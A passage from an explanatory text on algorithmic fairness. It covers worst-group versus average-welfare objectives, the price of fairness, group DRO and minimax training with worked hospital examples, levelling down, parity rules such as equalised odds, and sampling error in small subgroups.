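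With balanced inputs, the worst-group choice lies where the frontier crosses the 45-degree line. The hospital can reach it by making the first switch and then applying the second to a random quarter of the patients it affects. This point minimizes a weighted average of the two groups' errors only when each group has a weight of one half. The average-error objective, which weights groups by size, would therefore accept it only if Red and Blue were equally large. Even then, the objective would not favor this point over the others between the first switch and the second, because they would all have the same average error of 16%.

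With skewed inputs, the worst-group objective is best met at Blue's best point. The average-error objective would be too if Blue were more than 2/7 of the patients, or about 29%. Neither objective favours going into the stretch where both groups' errors rise. Only a designer who values a small gap for its own sake would go there, which is an extreme form of levelling down because it makes Blue worse off as well.

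A formula in the paper shows how close the worst-group objective comes to that stretch. Liang and colleagues prove that a designer can find every point on the frontier by minimising a penalty of the form

a × Red's error + b × Blue's error + c × the gap

for some weights, with a and b positive and c zero or more. Setting c to zero and the other two weights to the population shares gives the average-error objective. Equal weights give the worst-group objective, because the sum of two numbers plus the gap between them is twice the larger number. In that case, Red's error has no effect on the penalty as long as it is below Blue's. If c is any higher than a, raising Red's error counts as an improvement.

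The last row of the table shows the hospital again, this time with a separate cut-off for each group. When group identity is an input and the algorithm can take any form, the feasible set is a rectangle. Its best corner, where each group has its own lowest error, is optimal under both objectives. Blue's error is 20% there, the same as under the worst-group objective without group identity, but achieving it no longer adds 4 points to Red's error. The frontier runs from this corner along the edge of the rectangle, where Blue's error stays at its lowest and Red's rises steadily. Using group identity this way is not always legal. US law, for example, bars lenders from basing decisions on an applicant's race or gender.

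Whether inputs are balanced or skewed depends on how they relate to the outcome. If the same test result predicts different outcomes in the two groups, the inputs are balanced, at least under squared-error loss. If it predicts the same outcome in both groups but less accurately in Blue, the inputs are skewed towards Red. Liang and colleagues cite research showing that health-care costs predict medical needs better for white patients than for Black patients, and that scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, predict future grades better for high-income students.

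The two objectives can agree even when accuracy is unequal in this way. If inputs relate to the outcome in the same way for both groups, apart from the noise, one algorithm is best for both groups and optimal under both objectives. Blue's error is still higher than Red's, but changing the weights won't reduce it, so Blue needs better data. Liang and colleagues examined two widely used health-care datasets and found one skewed. In the other, both groups' best points lay on the 45-degree line, which is possible only if they are the same point, so there was no trade-off to make.

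The paper also considers a regulator who controls the inputs while someone who cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm. Suppose Red and Blue are equally large, and a test is always right for Red and right 60% of the time for Blue. Without the test, the algorithm can only guess, and both groups have an error rate of 50%. With it, the error rates are 0% for Red and 40% for Blue. A regulator who wanted the smallest gap between the groups would ban the test, but one who wanted to minimize either the average error or the worst-off group's error would allow it, since it lowers both.

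In practice, analysts have to estimate the feasible set from a sample. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, provide an estimator and statistical tests. Analysts can use one of the tests to check whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier. This has a legal use, because a job applicant who challenges a hiring algorithm in the US may have to show that a less discriminatory one would have met the employer's needs equally well.

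### The price of fairness

None of these conditions limits how much average welfare an institution can lose by choosing the allocation that is best for the worst-off group. According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced a measure of this loss in 2011, called the *price of fairness*. It is the share of the highest attainable total welfare that an institution loses by choosing the fair allocation.

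They also proved upper bounds on it. Suppose n parties have welfare levels of zero or more, the attainable levels form a convex set, and every party could reach the same maximum if the institution cared about no one else. The price of maximin is then at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

and the price of proportional fairness, the α = 1 case of alpha fairness, is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n

| Parties | Maximin | Proportional fairness |
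|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 9 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

For two parties, the maximin bound is exactly 1/9, and the following case reaches it. Two districts share 120 hours of nursing. A point of welfare takes 2 hours in the first district and 1 hour in the second, and neither district can gain more than 60 points. The highest total is 90, with 30 points in the first district and 60 in the second. Maximin gives each district 40 points, for a total of 80, which is 1/9 less than the highest total.

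The bound rises so steeply because a few extreme cases determine it. In the worst case with 99 parties, 50 must share a single unit of welfare, and the other 49 could each have a whole unit while taking almost nothing from the 50. The highest possible total is about 50. Under maximin, everyone gets about 0.02, because giving the 49 any more would slightly reduce the welfare of the 50, and the total is about 2. An institution with a conflict this lopsided would probably notice it and choose another rule.

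The assumption of equal maximums also matters. If one party can reach 1,000 and the other only 1, and they share a budget that could pay for either maximum, maximin gives each of them just under 1. The total is about 2 out of a possible 1,000, a loss of 99.8% with only two parties.

In ordinary cases, the loss in average welfare tends to be much smaller, partly because most resources have diminishing returns. Suppose an agency divides 100 hours of tutoring between two schools, and x hours produce a gain of 4√x in the first school and 3√x in the second. The highest total gain is 50, with 64 hours and a gain of 32 in the first school, and 36 hours and a gain of 18 in the second. Maximin gives 36 hours to the first school and 64 to the second, so each gains 24 and the total is 48. The worse-off school's gain rises by a third, while the total falls by 4%. Giving each school 50 hours lowers the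 total by only about 1%. At the average-welfare optimum, the last hour adds the same amount in either school, so moving the first few hours barely changes the total.

The size of the loss also depends on what counts as total welfare. In the 100-place example with B's gain at 10, the worst-group objective lowers the overall mean from 58 to 57, a loss of 1.7%. But most of that welfare would exist without the programme. The places themselves produce 1,000 units of welfare instead of 2,000, a loss of 50%. Both figures are correct, though a finance ministry assessing the programme would probably look at the second.

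The choice of fairness rule can change how much profit a lender gives up. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) compared loan policies on a German credit dataset by the lender's expected profit and the welfare of different groups of applicants. With separate thresholds for each group, policies that did well by the worst-off group kept about 98% of the lender's maximum profit. Removing all inequality between groups left the lender with less than 75%. These figures measure the lender's lost profit, so they do not show how the policies affected applicants' average welfare.

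### How the budget changes the cost

Extra money can widen or narrow the conflict. It does both in the 100-place example with B's gain at 10 as the number of places grows. Under the worst-group objective, B's members get places first. Once all 200 of them have places, further places cannot raise the lowest group mean, and in the table these are assumed to go to A.

| Places | Overall mean, average-welfare objective | Overall mean, worst-group objective | Difference |
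|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 | 57 | 1 |
| 200 | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| 800 | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| 900 | 73 | 72 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 74 | 0 |

The cost doubles as the budget rises from 100 to 200 places, stays level until everyone in A has a place under the average-welfare objective, and disappears when there is a place for everyone. With B's gain at 25, the objectives instead agree up to about 160 places, when B catches up with A. They then disagree until about 400 places, by which point everyone in B has a place under both objectives, and A has caught up again.

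*Effect of Resources on the Efficiency-Fairness Tradeoff for Allocation Problems* (Singh, Kanich and Kash, 2026) gives a general account of such changes. It compares the allocation with the highest average welfare to the one that makes the groups' welfare as equal as possible. Equality is a different aim from maximin, but in the paper's two-group examples the equal allocation also maximises the welfare of the worst-off group.

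The first example has constant returns. Each unit of the resource adds 2 to the welfare of group 1 or 1 to the welfare of group 2. The efficient allocation gives everything to group 1, while the allocation that equalizes welfare gives group 2 two-thirds of the resource. The second example has diminishing returns, as when extra workers shorten the time needed to finish a fixed set of jobs. A group that receives r units has welfare 1 − 1/(2r) if it is group 1 and 1 − 1/r if it is group 2.

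| Returns | Units | Mean welfare, efficient | Mean welfare, equal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Constant | 10 | 10.00 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Diminishing | 2 | 0.271 | 0.250 | 0.021 |
| Diminishing | 10 | 0.854 | 0.850 | 0.004 |

Multiplying the budget by five multiplies the welfare lost to equality by five under constant returns, but divides it by five under diminishing returns. Singh and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for a broad class of welfare functions. In this class, multiplying the resource by s multiplies either welfare or the shortfall from some maximum by a fixed power of s. They call the first kind "need-based" and the second "outcome-based", although their "need" refers to how much of the resource a group receives relative to its requirements, not how badly off the group is.

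Policing can have roughly constant or diminishing returns, depending on why officers matter to a neighbourhood. If they matter because people feel safer when they see them, each officer may add about the same benefit, and the choice between the two allocations matters more as the force grows. If they matter because they prevent crime, returns probably diminish, and a larger force makes the choice matter less.

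The price of fairness can hide these effects because it is a ratio. In the constant-returns example, it is one-third at every budget, while the welfare at stake grows fivefold. Singh and colleagues therefore advise against relying on it to compare budgets, and they give the same warning about measuring inequality by the ratio of two groups' costs. If a city hires more street sweepers and cuts the wait for sweeping from 2 days to 6 hours in one district and from 1 day to 3 hours in another, the first district still waits twice as long, but the difference has shrunk from a day to 3 hours.

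Singh and colleagues simulated restaurant inspections in Chicago to test the theory on real data. The city's health department had developed a model to predict which restaurants would have critical violations, the kind most likely to cause food poisoning, so that inspectors could visit those first. In a two-month trial on past inspections, the model's schedule would have found violations 7 days earlier on average. But the model had partly learned which inspectors were strict. Because strict inspectors tended to work in particular parts of the city, the schedule would have given some regions earlier inspections by delaying those in others.

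The simulation used more than 18,000 inspection records from 2011 to 2014 and compared the department's schedule with one designed to treat the city's nine regions more equally. A region's welfare was the number of days left in the schedule after inspectors visited a restaurant with a critical violation. The simulation varied the number of inspectors from 2 to 35 but kept the number of inspections fixed, so a small team could take years to finish work that the full team completed in two months.

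As the number of inspectors grew, the two schedules became more similar in both average welfare and the differences between regions, as the theory predicts when returns diminish. The fairer schedule never achieved full equality because it had to rely on predictions of where the violations were. When Singh and colleagues instead measured the average delay and the ratios between regions' delays, adding inspectors shortened the delays but left the apparent trade-off largely unchanged. City officials who looked only at those ratios could conclude that hiring more inspectors would not improve fairness.

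## Training prediction models for the worst-served group

Many allocations depend on a prediction model, whose developer has to choose between the average and the worst-off group before anyone sets a cut-off or a budget. Training a model means adjusting its parameters until its predictions fit a set of past cases. The developer measures the fit with a *loss*, a number for each case that grows as the prediction gets further from the truth. The same parameters are rarely best for every case, so the trained model depends on how the developer combines the losses.

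### Average loss and worst-group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training cases. Every case counts equally, so a group that makes up 2% of the data has 2% of the weight. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest. If L(g) is the model's average loss on group g and p(g) is the group's share of the data, the two aims are

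ordinary training: minimise Σ p(g) × L(g), summing over all groups

group DRO: minimise the largest L(g)

Group DRO takes its name from distributionally robust optimisation, a wider family of methods for preparing a model for data that differ from its training data. The developer specifies a range of populations on which the model might be used and minimises the loss in the worst of them. In group DRO, the range covers every possible mixture of the groups, so the developer is again playing against an adversary who can pick any group.

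Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a training algorithm for group DRO. It gives each group a weight and then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the model's current loss on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η controls how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
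3. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.
4. Return to step 1 with the new parameters and weights.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days its patients will stay, using a model that predicts the same number, θ, for everyone. Red patients, 80% of the total, all stay 2 days, and Blue patients all stay 6. The loss is the squared error. Ordinary training chooses the overall mean, θ = 2.8. Red's loss is then 0.64, Blue's is 10.24 and the average is 2.56.

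We now run group DRO from this model, with an initial weight of 0.5 for each group and η = 0.1. Step 2 multiplies Red's weight by e^0.064, or 1.07, and Blue's by e^1.024, or 2.78. After rescaling, Red's weight is 0.28 and Blue's is 0.72. In step 3, the slope of the weighted loss is 2 × (0.28 × 0.8 − 0.72 × 3.2), or about −4.2, so raising θ lowers that loss. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises by 0.42 to 3.22. Blue's loss falls from 10.24 to about 7.7, while Red's rises to 1.5 and the average loss rises to 2.7.

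Blue still has the higher loss, so its weight keeps growing and θ keeps rising. If θ passes 4, Red becomes the worst-served group and its weight starts to rise again. The process settles at θ = 4, where both groups have a loss of 4 and a weight of one half, although Blue patients are only a fifth of the total.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained only on the group with the highest loss at each step, was unstable. Changing the groups' weights gradually avoids this instability, and each pass through the data is less than 5% slower than in ordinary training. When the loss is a convex function of the parameters, the gap between the model's worst-group loss and the lowest attainable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps.

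### Minimax fairness and its relaxed version

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) pursue the same objective in *Minimax Group Fairness*. They call it *minimax* because it minimises the maximum group error. They describe training as a game between a regulator, who sets the group weights, and a learner, who trains the model. In each round, the learner finds the best model for the current weights, and the regulator then raises the weights of groups with high errors, using the same exponential formula. The final predictor is a random draw from all the models trained along the way, so two patients with identical records may get different predictions.

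With K groups and losses between 0 and 1, (ln K)/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the highest group error within ε of its minimum. With an ε of 0.01, that is about 6,900 rounds for four groups and about 23,000 for a hundred, only a little over three times as many. The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round. This is feasible for linear regression, but for yes-or-no decisions the learner has to minimise a smoother substitute for the error rate, and the guarantee then applies to the substitute.

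The minimax algorithm has two advantages over training a separate model for each group, which would also minimise the highest group error. It works for groups that overlap, such as women and Black defendants, and the finished model does not need a person's group as an input, which helps where the law forbids using that information.

The relaxed version of the algorithm lets the developer trade worst-group error against overall error. It minimises overall error while keeping every group's error at or below a cap, γ. This cap applies the floor from the earlier discussion of compromise rules to errors instead of welfare. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the population. While a group's error is above γ, the algorithm adds weight in proportion to the excess. Once the error falls below γ, the added weight shrinks, but never below zero.

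| Cap on any group's loss | Prediction | Red's loss | Blue's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.80 | 0.64 | 10.24 | 2.56 |
| 7 | 3.35 | 1.83 | 7.00 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 3.76 | 3.11 | 5.00 | 3.49 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

*The relaxed objective in the hospital example.*

The first reductions in Blue's loss raise the average loss only slightly. Introducing a cap of 7 raises the average by about 0.1 per unit reduction in Blue's loss, while tightening the cap from 5 to 4 raises it by 0.5 per unit. A hospital that wants to keep both losses low might therefore stop tightening the cap well before it reaches the minimax model.

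Diana and colleagues found similar curves in real data. They used COMPAS, a dataset of Florida arrest records, and limited false positives, where a model wrongly predicts that someone will reoffend. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% for the worst-served group. Capping the rate at 5% for every group gave an overall error of 39%, and capping it at zero gave 44%. A model can always meet a cap of zero by never predicting reoffending, but such a model can't distinguish people who will reoffend from those who won't.

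### Lexicographic fairness

With more than two groups, several models may have the same highest group error but different error rates for the other groups. Suppose three groups of equal size have error rates of 20%, 18% and 4% under one model, and 20%, 12% and 12% under another. Both models are minimax. With its cap at 20%, the relaxed algorithm picks the first model because that model has a lower overall error, 14% rather than 14.7%.

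The rule in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) would select the second model. It applies leximin to group error rates, so among the minimax models it next minimises the second-highest error, which is 12% here instead of 18%.

The rule is harder to use on real data than leximin is on known welfare levels, because a developer can only estimate error rates. In an example from Diana and colleagues, one model has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% for three groups, and another has 52%, 0% and 50%. The exact rule selects the first model, because its highest error is lower. But if the developer slightly misjudges the lowest achievable maximum and allows 51%, the rule also permits tossing a coin between the two models, which gives errors of 51%, 25% and 25%. This halves the second-highest error but raises the lowest from 0% to 25%. An arbitrarily small misjudgement can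 cause the same jump if the second model's error for the first group is close enough to 50%.

For this reason, Diana and colleagues define approximate fairness by building the tolerance into each stage, rather than simply requiring each error to be close to its exact target. The target for the third group then depends on which models passed the first two stages. They also limit the sum of any two groups' errors instead of the second-highest error, the sum of any three instead of the third-highest, and so on. The two sets of limits are equivalent in the exact case, but sums are much easier for an algorithm to handle because they keep the problem convex.

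### Why large models gained little at first

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether group DRO could stop large neural networks from relying on *spurious correlations*, patterns that hold in most of the training data but not in general. In one dataset, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can classify most of the birds correctly from the background alone. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are common in the contradictions.

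Each group combines a correct answer with a misleading feature. The smallest group in Waterbirds is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. These groups are worst-off only in the machine-learning sense.

With the usual training settings, networks trained with and without group DRO both had about 95% average accuracy on CelebA and 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. On MultiNLI, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.4%. It helped more on Waterbirds, raising worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

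The networks were large enough to memorise nearly all their training examples, including those from the rarest groups. Every group's training loss was therefore close to zero, so the same network was almost optimal under both objectives and the group weights had little effect. The networks still failed on new photographs of blond men because they had memorised the training photographs instead of learning to recognise the hair.

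The remedy was strong *regularisation*, which prevents a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One form penalises large parameter values, and another, early stopping, ends training before the network memorises the data. A network that cannot fit every example will get some wrong, and the objective determines which. With a strong penalty on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% under ordinary training and 86.7% under group DRO, so regularisation alone did not help the worst group.

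Small groups also need extra protection because training accuracy overstates how well a network will do on them. On Waterbirds, even with a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n training examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.04 for a group of 3,000. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

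The next table compares the methods after a wider search for good settings. "Fixed weights" means that every group has the same total weight throughout training, whatever its size.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
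| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

*Test accuracy in per cent.*

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. The drop in average accuracy is small partly because the worst-served groups are small. A 40-point rise in accuracy for a group with 1% of the cases adds only 0.4 points to the average, so the change in the average mostly reflects the loss of accuracy in larger groups.

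Fixed weights achieved most of the improvement on the two image datasets but made performance worse on MultiNLI, where they emphasized the rare group too much at the expense of others. Some small groups are easy to learn, so extra weight on them is wasted. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, there may be no fixed weights that produce the same model as group DRO. Even if such weights exist, finding them is as hard as running group DRO.

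### Medical images and very little data

These datasets had hundreds or thousands of examples from most groups. In medicine, data are often much scarcer. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested group DRO with similarly scarce data, along with four other methods for correcting a network that relies on a misleading feature. They used nine versions of five image datasets. In eight, the network had only 800 training images, and the smallest groups had 8 each.

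Two of the datasets, Camelyon17 and Follicles, are medical. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, some of it healthy and some with breast cancer that has spread. The hospitals' images differ in colour. The dataset has two versions. In the first, 98% of the healthy tissue comes from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other, so a network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. In the second, the healthy tissue is split evenly between the hospitals and only the cancerous tissue is split unevenly. Follicles shows ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. A network may rely on size to identify the stage, although size is an unreliable guide. The imbalance in Follicles is in the original data.

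| Dataset | Mean of group accuracies, ordinary training | Mean of group accuracies, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, both classes skewed | 55.3 | 72.6 | 9.2 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17, one class skewed | 75.4 | 81.0 | 42.1 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.2 | 48.1 | 66.7 |

*Test accuracy in per cent.*

Group DRO improved both measures in all three cases. The mean here weights every group equally, so a gain in a rare group raises it far more than it would raise an average over all patients. This mean could therefore have risen even if accuracy over all patients fell. The Follicles result is less certain than the others because it comes from only about 150 test images.

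The groups are combinations of a diagnosis and a hospital, or of a growth stage and a size. A higher worst-group accuracy on Camelyon17 means the network detects cancer more reliably when the images come from a different laboratory. This improvement may help patients at the less familiar hospital, but it is not evidence about differences by sex, age or ethnicity.

On the other six versions, the change in worst-group accuracy ranged from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 48.5. For blond hair in CelebA, group DRO gained 1 or 2 points, compared with the 41 that Sagawa and colleagues had gained. The earlier study used 162,770 training images, including 1,387 of blond men, while Delzer and Bender used 800, including 8 of blond men. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training. Most of these networks fitted their training images perfectly, so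 they started group DRO with the near-zero losses that had made it ineffective before.

No method was best on every version. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds artificially altered images to the training data, had the highest mean group accuracy in six of the nine versions, but it relied on a second network, trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert. On the second version of Camelyon17, it reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and group DRO did better than any other method. Some validation sets had as few as two images from a group, so which settings looked best was partly luck, and small differences between methods in this study mean little.

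### Levelling down

A developer who dislikes unequal error rates could require them to be equal instead of minimising the highest. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana and colleagues show that this never gives any group a lower error rate than the minimax model does. Suppose the best model with equal errors has an error rate of e in every group. The developer could also have chosen this model under the minimax objective, so the minimax model's highest group error is at most e, and therefore so is every other group's.

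If some group does strictly better than the worst-off group under the minimax model, equalizing their errors requires *levelling down*, which means making the better-off group worse off while helping no one. Diana and colleagues point out that one can build the best equal-error model by finding the minimax model and then deliberately adding errors in every group that does better than the worst-off one.

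They compared minimax and equal-error models on records of bicycle rentals in Seoul, treating the four seasons as groups. The models differed only in winter and autumn, when the equal-error model made larger errors. On the COMPAS training data, with groups defined by race and sex, the minimax model had error rates between 29.5% and 32.5%, while the equal-error model had 38% to 39% in every group. Even the worst-served group's error rate rose by about 6 points. Adding errors only in the groups that the minimax model served better would have equalized the rates at 32.5%, so the further increase probably reflects the limits of the simple type of classifier that both approaches used.

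A minimax model can produce nearly equal errors across groups even though it isn't trained to equalize them. When Diana and colleagues predicted violent crime in US communities, grouped by their largest racial group, three of the groups ended with almost the same error and only the mostly white communities had a lower one. This is typical, because the algorithm keeps shifting weight to the worst-served group until another group's error is equally high. It stops when it can no longer reduce the worst group's error, whereas an equal-error algorithm has to continue until no gap remains.

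The proof covers only the error that both models are trained to control. It does not apply to demographic parity, for example, because a model that selects equal shares of two groups may still make more errors in one of them. The proof also applies only to the training data. On new cases the guarantee is approximate, and it is weakest for the smallest groups.

One reply to the levelling-down objection from defenders of parity is that equality can be valuable without being the only thing of value. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, notes that most egalitarians also care about welfare. They can say that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect but worse overall. Gustafsson argues, however, that the objection still limits how much weight inequality can have, at least on one way of measuring how bad it is.

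Suppose the badness of inequality is w times the sum of the welfare gaps between all pairs of people. Making the best-off of 1,000 people worse off by one point loses one point of welfare but shrinks each of 999 gaps by one point. This counts as an improvement if w is greater than 1/999, so the limit on w is 1/999. At that limit, a point of welfare for the worst-off person counts twice as much as it would without any concern for equality, and a point for the best-off person counts for nothing. An egalitarian who accepts the limit therefore adopts one of the rank-weighted rules described earlier, under which harming one person without helping another is never an improvement.

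Another reply is that parity concerns how an institution should treat people, whatever the effect on their welfare. On this view, a court or a public hospital owes every group equally accurate decisions, so using a less equal model could be wrong even if it made fewer mistakes in every group. This avoids the objection, but a hospital that chose the more equal model would still have to explain to a misdiagnosed patient why it used a model it knew was less accurate for people like them.

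Parity rules are also useful in practice, because a gap in error rates is easy to check and may show that a developer collected too little data on one group. A cap on every group's error, as in the relaxed algorithm, can put the same pressure on developers to find better data without rewarding them for adding errors in other groups. If no model trained on the existing data meets the cap, the developer has to find better data or not use the model.

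### When a welfare rule produces parity

Some parity rules compare selection rates across groups rather than error rates. A welfare rule can produce equal selection rates without requiring them. In the 100-place example with B's gain at 10, alpha fairness applied to groups gives 10% of each group a place when α is about 1.68. With B's gain at 25, a place does more good in B even at α = 0, so no value of α equalizes selection rates.

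Chen and colleagues studied this question for three parity rules, including demographic parity. In their model, a protected group starts with lower welfare than everyone else, the benefit of selection varies within each group, and the institution selects the people in each group who benefit most. Demographic parity maximises welfare only if, at equal selection rates, the last person selected from each group raises the alpha-fairness score by the same amount.

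In one scenario, protected candidates tend to benefit less from being selected, for example because their job interviews are less likely to lead to offers. If the institution selects 60% of all candidates, demographic parity is optimal at α = 0.83. At α = 1, which is the widely used proportional fairness, the institution should select a larger share of the protected group than of the others. In another scenario, some protected candidates would benefit more than anyone else, for example talented people from poor families who are admitted to a university. Parity is then optimal at an even lower α, because those candidates already rank highly under the average-welfare objective. Parity therefore often does less for a disadvantaged group than a moderate concern for the worse-off would require.

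The opposite happens when selection would harm part of the protected group, as in the earlier mortgage case. If the lender approves 80% of all applicants, no value of α leads to demographic parity, because parity would require lending to people whom the loans would make worse off.

The other two rules take account of who is qualified. *Equalised odds*, in the form that Chen and colleagues use, requires the institution to select the same share of the qualified people in each group. *Predictive rate parity* requires the same share of the selected people in each group to be qualified. These rules were at the centre of a dispute over COMPAS, the risk-scoring software behind the Florida data. The news organisation ProPublica called the software unfair because it violated equalised odds, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it satisfied predictive rate parity.

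Suppose 50% of the protected group and 65% of everyone else are qualified, which makes 60% of the population, and that the institution selects qualified people before unqualified ones within each group. What each rule requires then depends on how many people it selects:

| Share of population selected | Equalised odds | Predictive rate parity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21% of the protected group, 27% of others | Met by any split that selects only qualified people |
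| 60% | Met only by selecting exactly the qualified people | Met only by selecting exactly the qualified people |
| 80% | Met by any split that includes all qualified people | 67% of the protected group, 87% of others |

When the institution selects as many people as are qualified, equalised odds and predictive rate parity both require it to make no mistakes, so neither lets it help the disadvantaged group. When there are fewer places than qualified people, predictive rate parity is satisfied almost automatically, and equalised odds usually corresponds to a lower α than demographic parity does. When the institution selects more people than are qualified, equalised odds is satisfied almost automatically, and only predictive rate parity imposes a real constraint.

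Chen and colleagues think this last case may apply to parole. If a parole board has held a protected group to stricter criteria, the members it releases will reoffend less often than other parolees. Lowering their predictive rate to that of other parolees would then mean releasing more members of the group, as would using a higher α.

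## How the choice of groups and small samples change the verdict

The worst-group objective is undefined until someone divides people into groups. If everyone is in one group, the lowest group mean is the overall mean, so the objective is the same as average welfare. If each person is a separate group, it becomes individual maximin, which maximizes the welfare of the worst-off person. Most real divisions lie between these extremes, and the choice among them can determine who gets help.

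### Three divisions, three allocations

Suppose an agency has 100 places on a programme for 1,000 people, who differ by sex and age.

| | People | Welfare | Gain from a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 400 | 50 | 12 |
| Older women | 100 | 80 | 16 |
| Younger men | 400 | 65 | 18 |
| Older men | 100 | 40 | 8 |

Whatever the division, the agency finds the worst-off group and gives the places to the members who would gain most.

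| Division | Worst-off group and its mean | Who gets the places | Overall mean afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone, 58 | Younger men | 59.8 |
| Sex | Women, 56 | Older women | 59.6 |
| Age | Younger people, 57.5 | Younger men | 59.8 |
| Sex and age | Older men, 40 | Older men | 58.8 |

Older men are the worst off of the four groups, but this doesn't show when people are divided by sex alone or by age alone. The more numerous younger men raise the average for men, and the well-off older women raise the average for older people. Dividing by sex alone sends every place to older women, the best-off group in the table. Younger women get nothing under any division, although they belong to both the worse-off sex and the worse-off age group.

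Dividing people into finer groups can only lower the lowest group mean or leave it unchanged, because when a group is split, at least one part must have a mean no higher than that of the whole. Finer groups can therefore reveal disadvantage that coarser ones hide, but their number grows exponentially with the number of attributes, as *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) points out. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, or 59,049 overlapping groups if a group can leave some attributes unspecified.

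Even when the division into groups is fixed, different software can select different groups to help. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested corrections to an early warning system, two of which treated the smallest group as the deprived one. For residency status, selecting the group with the lowest rate of positive predictions instead led to a different choice.

### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a model is 90% accurate for each of ten groups, and a developer tests it on 50 cases from each. The lowest of the ten measured accuracies will average about 83% by chance alone, even though the model serves all ten groups equally well. With 500 cases per group, the lowest would average about 88%, and with 100 groups of 50 cases, about 78%.

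The error also affects which group the developer tries to help. Suppose an eleventh group, with 5,000 test cases, has a true accuracy of only 88%. Its measured accuracy will be close to 88%, but at least one of the ten small groups will usually score lower by chance. The developer would correctly identify the worst-served group less than 5% of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes two mistakes that come from ignoring sampling error: treating random variation as bias, and overlooking small but real disparities in large groups.

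Small groups are common even in large datasets. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew a sample of 5,000 from the records of US diabetes patients. The sample included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the sample by sex, age and ethnicity produced 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023), a model that predicted people's occupations usually recognised female surgeons less often than male ones, but in some of the smaller samples the gap was reversed.

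Summary measures such as the gap between the best and worst groups exaggerate differences for the same reason. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, give an exact formula for one such measure, the variance between groups:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the ten-group example, the groups' true accuracies are all the same, but the measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance from the measured variance. They applied the correction to a model that predicts income from US census records. The model's true positive rates clearly seemed to differ by race and by age before the correction, but afterwards the data were consistent with no difference. The correction gives a more accurate estimate of the overall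 spread, but it doesn't identify the worst-served group.

### What the remedies give up

*Confidence bounds* show how uncertain each group's score is. If a model is right in 45 of a group's 50 cases, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. A developer who acts only when the whole interval is below some standard will miss small groups that are badly served, while one who acts whenever any part of the interval is below it will direct effort to groups merely because they are small.

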